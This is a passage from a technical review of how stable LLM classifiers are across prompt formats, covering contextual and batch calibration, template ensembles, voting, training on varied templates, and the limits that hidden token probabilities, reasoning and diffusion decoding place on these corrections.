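| Channel prompting | 32.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| **Lowest standard deviation** | | | | |
| No correction | 12.5 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 57.5 |
| Channel prompting | 80.0 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 25.0 |

Contextual calibration had the best average more often than the other two methods on three of the four datasets, but it had the lowest variation least often on every dataset except TREC. The contrast was very large on DBPedia. This is again partly because poor classifiers can be steady. Without calibration or demonstrations, Falcon 40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters, had a mean accuracy of 45% on DBPedia and a standard deviation of 3 points. Contextual calibration raised the mean to 69% and the standard deviation to 8 points. Most users would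 prefer the calibrated classifier, even though it depends more on the template.

Voronov and colleagues concluded that neither channel prompting nor contextual calibration consistently reduces sensitivity to the format. They also found that a good template for one method is often a poor one for another. They ranked 30 templates for each method and measured the overlap between pairs of top-ten lists, dividing the number of templates in both lists by the number in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 depending on the dataset and the pair of methods, while two random top tens would score about 0.2. Someone who chooses a template before adding calibration may therefore need a different one afterwards.

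This also makes published comparisons hard to trust. The papers that introduced the methods compared here had no templates in common, so an apparent advantage of one correction over another can come from a lucky choice of format.

### Averaging over templates

The proposed remedy is a template ensemble. The user writes the same task in several templates, runs the text through each, averages the probabilities for each label, and picks the label with the highest average. For most models, accuracy stopped improving at four or five templates. Using five templates requires five runs per text, plus the content-free runs for each template if the user also calibrates.

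The table averages the published results for nine models from the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon families, prompted with two demonstrations. Each cell gives the mean accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the average standard deviation in percentage points.

| | SST-2 | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| One template, no correction | 77.4 (15.9) | 33.7 (8.8) |
| One template, contextual calibration | 82.7 (14.0) | 42.2 (9.3) |
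| Five templates, no correction | 85.8 (6.3) | 40.3 (6.8) |
| Five templates, contextual calibration | 92.3 (2.3) | 52.9 (3.6) |

Contextual calibration alone raised accuracy but left the variation roughly unchanged. Averaging over templates reduced the variation, and combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy and the least variation. The standard deviations are not strictly comparable, since those for one template cover 30 runs and those for five templates cover five random seeds, but the difference on SST-2 is large.

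The two methods work well together because calibration removes each template's bias, and averaging smooths out disagreements that have other causes. Suppose a model reads a negative review with three templates and assigns Positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.35. The average is 0.57, so the ensemble predicts Positive because of one badly biased template. If "N/A" scores 0.97 with the biased template and 0.50 with the others, contextual calibration lowers the 0.95 to 0.37 and leaves the other two unchanged. The average falls to 0.37, and the ensemble predicts Negative.

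Voronov and colleagues repeated the experiment with two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With a single template, contextual calibration lowered the standard deviation in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and the average fell from 10.1 points to 7.9. This is a better result than for the nine base models, but two models are a small sample. Ensembling five templates without the correction lowered the average to 2.1, and adding the correction lowered it only slightly more, to 1.9. The correction still raised the ensembles' mean accuracy from about 74% to 80%, but only because of gains on DBPedia and, to a small extent, SST-2. Mean accuracy didn't change on TREC and fell on AGNews.

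### Batch calibration on 52 tasks

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of remedies for prompt brittleness, tested batch calibration, so its results provide no direct evidence about "N/A" or other content-free inputs. It covered 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with one to nine billion parameters, and ten formats per task. The formats differed only in details such as capitalization, separators, spacing, and whether the options were labeled with letters or numbers. The two demonstrations and their order stayed fixed.

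For each model, they computed the spread on every task with and without a remedy and tested whether the average difference across the 52 tasks differed significantly from zero. Batch calibration reduced the spread significantly on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight. Template ensembles reduced the spread on four models. The batch calibration result is the best evidence that subtracting an offset makes accuracy more stable across formats. It fits the algebra above, in which prompts that differ only in bias agree completely after the correction.

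The ensembles lowered accuracy here, whereas they had raised it for Voronov and colleagues. Seleznyov and colleagues traced the loss to individual formats that did very badly and skewed the average probabilities.

Every method did worse when each dataset was thinned out until the most common class made up 90% of the examples, and batch calibration declined the most. Performance was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which treats all classes symmetrically and, unlike accuracy, gives no credit for always choosing the common one. Batch calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while that of plain few-shot prompting improved from 2.9 to 2.7. The experiment measured the quality of the answers but not how much they varied across prompt formats, so the calibrated answers may have stayed consistent while getting worse.

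Picking the most probable option from the label probabilities was enough on its own to make accuracy more stable across formats. For all eight models, accuracy varied less with this method than when the model wrote out its answer one most probable token at a time (greedy decoding). The average standard deviation was about 3.3 points for the most probable option and 8.3 for written answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 1.5 and 16. A written answer had to match the correct one exactly after normalisation, so some of the extra variation may come from formats that led a model to phrase its answer differently.

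Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. For these models they used a majority vote over prompt formats, which needs only the answers, instead of batch calibration, because providers often withhold the probabilities that calibration requires.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
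| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3, majority vote | 74.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote | 62.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The large models were several times steadier than the small ones, although their spread still reached eight to ten points on some tasks. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 but also more sensitive to the format. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task without reducing accuracy. It protects against a single bad format better than averaging does, because a template that gives an extreme probability still gets only one vote. In the three-template example, the vote is Negative even without correction, because two of the three templates give that answer. Voronov and colleagues had found that voting did poorly on tasks with many classes, where the votes can scatter.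 The tasks of Seleznyov and colleagues had few options for votes to scatter over, with at most four in the classification tasks.

### Flips when the labels change order

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (August 2026) directly measured how often answers changed between two versions of a prompt. Its tasks use ordered labels, such as five grades from "very negative" to "very positive". One version numbers the grades from 1 for very negative to 5 for very positive, and the other reverses the numbers in both the instructions and the demonstrations. For a text it judged very positive, a consistent model would answer 5 under the first numbering and 1 under the second. The researchers converted the numbers back into grades and calculated the share of texts whose grade had changed.

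They first tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 film reviews. Reversing the numbers changed from 8.5% of the grades (GPT-5.4) to 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). Reordering the 25 demonstrations changed 10% to 33% of the grades, and moving some or all of them after the review changed 13.5% to 61.5%. The figures for demonstrations are higher partly because a review was counted as changed if any of several arrangements changed its grade.

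Some flips come from random sampling rather than from changes to the prompt. When the models sampled their answers, as many deployed systems do, running the identical prompt twice changed up to 16% of the grades. For six of the ten models, reversing the numbers changed significantly more grades than repeating the prompt did. For the other four, the randomness was large enough to hide any effect of the numbering. A flip rate from a system that samples its answers therefore needs a repeat run for comparison.

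The researchers tested contextual calibration on a smaller open model, Qwen3 8B, using five datasets with three sets of demonstrations each. They calibrated each numbering separately with "N/A" and compared the results with PriDe's. PriDe estimates the model's preference for each number from ten real texts run under both numberings, then divides the model's probabilities by that preference. The corrected results in the table are the uncorrected results plus the reported average changes.

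| | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.6 | 12.7 |
| PriDe | 56.5 | 13.4 |
| Contextual calibration | 52.7 | 16.0 |

Neither correction reduced the flips. The increase under contextual calibration varied a lot (standard deviation 4.6 points), so the harm is uncertain. The test covered only one model of moderate size and used one content-free string, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged over three.

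Accuracy may have fallen because three of the five datasets include the label "neutral", which is a sensible grade for a text that reads "N/A". Contextual calibration treats any preference for "neutral" on that input as bias, and so makes the label harder to predict for real texts. The extra flips could come from unequal errors under the two numberings, as in the algebra above. The study doesn't test either explanation.

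Two other changes worked better. Merging the five grades into three lowered the flip rate under reversed numbers by 16.3 points, and merging them into two lowered it by 17.3, presumably because a text near the border between two grades can no longer flip once those grades are merged. The other change was to show the model one reference text per grade, ask which is closest to the new text, and take a majority vote over several groups of references. On the datasets with more than two classes, this lowered the flip rate by 18.1 points and accuracy by only 0.7. It takes one run per group of references, and this setup used five groups.

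The same experiments show that accuracy and agreement are only loosely connected. Letting Qwen3 8B reason before answering raised accuracy by 3.0 points but also raised the flip rate under reversed numbers by 9.4 points. The version without instruction tuning was 7.2 points more accurate than the tuned one, but its answers changed much more often when the demonstrations were moved.

### What the tests on recent models leave open

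There is little evidence on content-free corrections across many formats for models released in 2025 and 2026. The ordinal study covers only a reversed numbering. Guo and Yuan applied content-free corrections to Qwen3.5 and other models while changing the label words and the number of demonstrations, but they counted how many classifiers collapsed, not how many answers changed. Li and colleagues checked Task Calibration with four extra templates and sets of label words per dataset, on models from 2023 and 2024. A direct test would apply a content-free correction to current models across ten or more formats and report both flip rates and accuracy.

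Prompt brittleness still needs a remedy. In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested models built to return probabilities over a fixed list of answers. One task was to assign a priority to customer support tickets under a stated rule. When the same rule was reworded, the accuracy of Jev, a commercial model, varied by 24 points, and that of three open models varied by 12 to 18 points. The model with the smallest range, 7 points, was barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer, so this is another case where stability is undesirable.

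### Training on many templates

If an offset can't make prompts agree, one alternative is to train the model on many versions of each prompt. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared ways to do this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with unfamiliar kinds of task. Answers were scored with Rouge-L, which measures how much of an answer's word sequence matches the reference. Under every training method, the gap between the best and worst templates stayed at 40% to 57% of performance.

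That figure isn't comparable with the spreads in the calibration studies, because the templates here differed in wording and structure as well as punctuation, and the models wrote their answers freely. But it shows that training hasn't solved the problem at this scale.

The simplest method was usually the best. It uses only one template in each training batch, so each update to the model comes from a single template. With this method, the smallest Llama model scored 0.363 on the worst template, up from 0.210 when it was trained on one template per dataset. Putting all the templates for an example into the same batch worked less well. The templates then pulled 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions, and the gap between templates narrowed mainly because the score on the best template fell.

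More elaborate methods penalise the model for treating two versions of a prompt differently. One of them, PPCL, penalises differences between the output probabilities. With the Llama models, PPCL brought the outputs closer together than any other method on held-out examples from the training tasks, but it lost that advantage on new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that such penalties rarely beat plain training on varied templates.

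Seleznyov and colleagues had reached a similar result with smaller format changes. Training on varied formats raised accuracy far more than batch calibration did, but it reduced the spread on only one of the eight models and increased it on another. Training with a consistency penalty produced a higher spread and lower accuracy than training without one. Batch calibration, which needs no training or labels, reduced the spread on more of these models than any other method they compared.

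## When label probabilities are hidden or the model writes first

Contextual calibration requires the probability of every label word at a known position in the output, with a prompt that stays the same except for the test input. This was easy with GPT-3 in 2021, because its interface returned token probabilities and the label came right after "Sentiment:". Several leading commercial models now return no token probabilities, and many write some text before they answer.

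### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's interface can return log-probabilities (logprobs) for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, according to the company's *Create chat completion* reference page. Whether a model returns them depends mostly on whether it reasons first, meaning that it generates intermediate steps before its answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, logprobs are available only when the user sets the reasoning effort to "none". *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule, but the two most capable models in that guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not offer the "none" setting.

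Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) demonstrates them on a task much like those used in this field. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The sample output includes all the log-probabilities the correction needs, equivalent to about 98% for "Neutral", 0.8% for "Positive" and 0.4% for "Negative".

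Google later removed the feature from newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that requests to two Gemini 3 models had suddenly begun to fail with an error message that logprobs were not supported. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and someone confirmed in a reply that it was intended for all Gemini 3 models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one is consistent with the error message.

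| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off, which is the default |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | Yes, up to 20 per position |
| Gemini 3 models | No |

The older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without reasoning, are only a temporary alternative because OpenAI plans to shut them down on January 14, 2027. Turning reasoning off on a newer model works, but the resulting offset can't correct the answers that model gives after reasoning.

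A list of 20 tokens can't cover a task with 77 labels, and it can omit a label even when the task has only two. Suppose that on "N/A" the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30, "Negative" is missing from the list, and the least likely token on the list has a probability of 0.001. "Negative" then has a probability of at most 0.001, so the user knows only that the log-odds in favour of Positive are at least $\ln 300 \approx 5.7$. OpenAI gives a generated token outside the top 20 a placeholder value of −9999. If a script used that value as the content-free log-probability of "Negative", the correction would add 9,999 to the Negative score of every review.

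The label also has to appear where the user expects it. A chat model may write "The sentiment is positive" instead of just "positive". The user can write the start of the model's reply so that the label must come next, but Google requires developers to remove such prefilled replies when they move to its newer Flash models. The user can also restrict the output to a fixed list of labels, as Dong did.

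### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

When an interface returns only the answer, a user can run the same prompt many times and count the labels. If the true probability of Positive is $p$, the standard error of its frequency over $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and 100 runs, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely establishes that the model favours Positive. In log-odds, the standard error is approximately $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, which grows with the bias.

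| True probability of Positive | Standard error with 100 runs (points) | The same in log-odds | Runs needed for an error of 0.1 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.9 | 0.20 | 417 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 10,101 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because 100 runs would produce about one Negative answer. They would produce none 37% of the time, which would make the formula divide by zero. Sampling is therefore least accurate for severe biases, where correction matters most.

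The correction needs a probability for each real review as well as the offset. A single answer gives a frequency of 100% for one label and 0% for the other, and dividing those frequencies by any pair of offsets leaves the answer unchanged. With 100 runs per input, 1,000 reviews and three content-free inputs take 100,300 runs, compared with 1,003 when the interface returns probabilities.

Even that may not be enough for close cases. In the earlier example, a review scored 58% Positive and "N/A" scored 61.8%, so the corrected answer was Negative. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 6.9 points, and the review would score higher than "N/A" more than a quarter of the time, reversing the answer. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 1,300 runs of each.

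OpenAI's interface can generate up to 128 answers per request, but OpenAI charges for the tokens in every answer. This is cheap if each answer is one word. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning each time, the 300 content-free runs alone produce 150,000 tokens, and any edit to the prompt means repeating those runs and paying for them again.

The temperature setting also affects how often the model gives each label. The model's logits are divided by the temperature before sampling, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, and at a temperature near zero the model almost always gives the same answer. With two labels, comparing a review with "N/A" at the same temperature still gives the same result in the long run, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order. But the frequencies no longer equal the model's original probabilities. OpenAI doesn't accept a temperature setting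 for GPT-6 models that are reasoning, and Google has dropped it for its newer Flash models.

Where an interface supports it, a setting called logit bias can reduce the number of samples needed. OpenAI's version adds a chosen number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit before sampling. Adding 100 to both label words should almost eliminate other answers without changing the ratio between their probabilities. Once the user has estimated the offset, they can subtract it from the label's logit and get the corrected answer with one run per review at a temperature of zero. This works only if each label is a single token and the model answers immediately. In a longer reply, the bias would also make the label words more likely throughout the text.

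Someone who can't do this much sampling can still look for a problem by running each of 200 real texts once and counting the labels. If the classes are balanced, 180 Positive answers would be a clear warning, but the count wouldn't correct the answer for any particular text. Majority voting over several prompt formats is another option.

### When the model reasons first

A content-free input works because the model must choose a label without any evidence. When the model reasons first, it might note that the user supplied no review and then choose a label by some rule for missing data. The label then reflects how the model handles missing input, which may have little to do with its bias on real reviews.

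In symbols, the probability of a label is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, C)\; P(y \mid r, x, C)$$

With "N/A" as $x$, much of the weight can go to reasoning that never occurs with a real review.

A hypothetical example shows how this correction can make an existing bias worse. Suppose a model is biased towards Positive and gives that answer on 70% of a balanced set of reviews. Given "N/A", it detects that the review is missing in 80% of runs and always answers Negative. In the other 20%, it guesses, answering Positive 70% of the time. The content-free frequency of Positive is therefore $0.2 \times 0.7 = 14\%$. If the model calls a particular review Positive in 30% of runs, dividing by the content-free frequencies gives $0.30/0.14 \approx 2.14$ for Positive and $0.70/0.86 \approx 0.81$ for Negative, so the correction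 changes the answer from Negative to Positive.

Reading the label's probability after a single piece of reasoning doesn't solve the problem, even on an open model that exposes every probability. After reasoning that ends with "so the review is negative", the label is close to certain. If Negative has a probability of 99.9%, its log-odds is 6.9. Subtracting the 0.48 measured for "N/A" in the earlier example leaves 6.4, so the label is still Negative. Any bias has already influenced the reasoning by the time the correction is applied.

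Real inputs are a better basis for estimating label bias here because, unlike content-free inputs, they don't lead the model to comment on missing text. Estimating label probabilities would still require repeated answers to real texts, but a labelled sample could show whether the model overuses one label after reasoning. A grader that writes a critique before its verdict needs the same check.

### Answers outside the label set

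Chat models often respond to a blank input by asking for the missing text or refusing. If "Please" has a 98% probability as the first token, the label words share at most 2%. Suppose "Positive" gets 0.3% and "Negative" gets 0.1%. Rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 75% and 25%, which looks like a strong preference even though the model would almost never give either answer. With sampling, few replies may contain a label. If 95 of 100 replies ask for the review, only five are left to estimate the bias, and the standard error is about 22 percentage points when a label's true share is 60%.

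Guo and Yuan had five models write answers to prompts without demonstrations, using ten pairs of label words. In 47 of the 50 combinations of model and label pair, at least 98% of the answers matched neither label, even though the inputs were real texts. A script could still read and rescale the label words' probabilities, but the log-odds compared two words that the models hardly ever wrote.

Demonstrations reduce but don't always eliminate answers outside the label set. LLaDA-Instruct, a diffusion model trained for chat, kept answering "neutral" on some two-label tasks until the prompt had enough demonstrations. When the labels were "right" and "left", Qwen3.5 gave other answers, such as "wrong" or "middle", 45% to 74% of the time when it had few demonstrations.

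Miscounting these answers can make a model look biased when it isn't. If 60 of 100 answers match neither label and the other 40 split evenly, a script that counts everything except Positive as Negative would report 80% Negative, although the model used both labels equally often. Guo and Yuan found a similar case in iLLaDA, another diffusion model. With "right" and "left" as labels, 37% to 80% of its answers matched neither, but the rest were 90% to 100% accurate. It is safer to report the share of invalid answers separately and to trust the offset only when that share is small for both the content-free input and the real texts.

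Dong's fixed list of labels prevents invalid answers, but it doesn't make "N/A" a better input. A model that would otherwise have output a request for the review now has to output a label, which may be a poor guide to how it labels real reviews. If the list includes "neutral", the correction can also penalise that label, as it may have done with Qwen3 8B.

### Split and capitalised label words

Reading the wrong version of a label word can also corrupt the offset. A tokeniser usually treats "Positive", "positive" and "positive" with a space before it as different tokens. Suppose that on "N/A" a model gives these probabilities:

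| | Capitalised | Lower case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Negative | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Counting only the capitalised tokens gives 40% Positive, which wrongly suggests that the model leans towards Negative. Adding each label's versions together first gives 56% Positive. The error cancels out if the model splits probability between versions in the same proportions for real reviews as for the content-free input, but this isn't guaranteed. The extra versions also take up places in a list of 20 tokens.

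This affects written answers too. Llama 3 tended to write "TRUE" and "FALSE" where the demonstrations used lower case. Guo and Yuan's procedure for reading answers skips blank lines at the start, compares whole words and ignores capitalisation. When they reread Llama 3's answers to one prompt with 30 demonstrations this way, the measured share of "true" rose from 25% to 85%, so the first reading got the direction of the bias wrong.

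Labels that split into several tokens are harder to handle through a commercial interface. Qwen3.5 splits "toxic" into "to" and "xic", so the user needs the probability of "xic" given "to". An interface that lists alternatives only for the answer it generated can't supply this if the model wrote "clean", because the alternatives at the second position are then tokens that might follow "clean". The user could prefill "to" where the provider allows it, but choosing single-token labels is simpler.

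### Correcting while a diffusion model writes

A diffusion language model can mask a token again while filling in masked positions if it has low confidence in that token. Guo and Yuan tested whether contextual calibration could work during this process. They measured the offset with the usual three content-free strings, then applied it to the two label words' logits before each round of masking. The models filled each answer's three positions in eight steps.

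The test used three diffusion models and covered 96 combinations of model, label pair and number of demonstrations. Guo and Yuan count four clean repairs, but only the first two in the table came close to an even split.

| Model and labels | Share of first label before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Base, "positive" and "negative" | 88.5% | 51.0% |
| LLaDA-Instruct, "positive" and "negative" | 90.0% | 50.0% |
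| iLLaDA, "easy" and "hard" | 96.0% | 76.5% |
| iLLaDA, "safe" and "unsafe", 12 demonstrations | 0.0% | 25.5% |

The last repair weakened as the prompt grew, and with 30 demonstrations the share of "safe" had fallen back to 4.5%. Some of the 96 combinations needed no repair, so 4 in 96 understates the method's success rate on the collapsed cases.

The correction made some cases worse that had been fine without it. With four demonstrations, LLaDA-Base answered "safe" 59.5% of the time before the correction and 22.5% after it, so the correction overshot. With "light" and "dark" as the labels, the share of the model's answers matching neither label rose from 1% to 23%.

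Subtracting the offset from LLaDA-Instruct's label scores reduced its "circle" answers to 68%, but applying it while the model wrote its answer left them at 99% or more. One possible reason is that each step changes the model's input for the next, so an offset measured in a single pass may no longer match the bias at later steps.

Label scores and written answers usually agree. Across 1,502 combinations from all five models, the share of answers with the first label differed between the two methods by less than 10 percentage points in 88% of combinations and by less than 30 in 95%. The main exception was LLaDA-Instruct with the labels "true" and "false". Its scores leaned slightly towards "false" on average and classified 65% to 94% of the texts correctly, but it wrote "true" 69% to 99% of the time. Removing the lean in those scores would push the written answers further towards "true", so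 a correction intended for written answers needs to be tested on them.

### Tasks with no list of labels

Many tasks have no fixed set of labels. *Calibrate Before Use* corrected the first token of short generated answers, but this correction doesn't extend to answers whose later words matter. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (May 2026) surveys methods that correct a model's output probabilities and concludes that they all need a known label set.

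Its experiments use ICLEval, a set of 12 tasks built from random strings so that a model has to learn from the demonstrations instead of recalling facts. Contextual calibration could run on only two of the tasks, Order Check and Duplication Check, which contain 400 of the 2,040 test items, because the implementation required single-token labels. Format Check also has a fixed set of labels, but each takes several tokens, so a version of the correction that covers whole labels might work there.

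String Completion, Dictionary Search and Format Cloning have no such list. The model has to reproduce a string or apply a format, and the right answer differs from one item to the next. Summaries, translations and open conversation have the same problem, and they can also have many acceptable answers.

The paper's alternative adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, to make the answers in the demonstrations more probable. On Format Check, this raised accuracy from 7% to 17% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 17% to 36% for Qwen3 4B. Accuracy on String Completion and Dictionary Search didn't change for either model. The method doesn't need a label set, but it requires log-probabilities and control over the input embeddings, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text.
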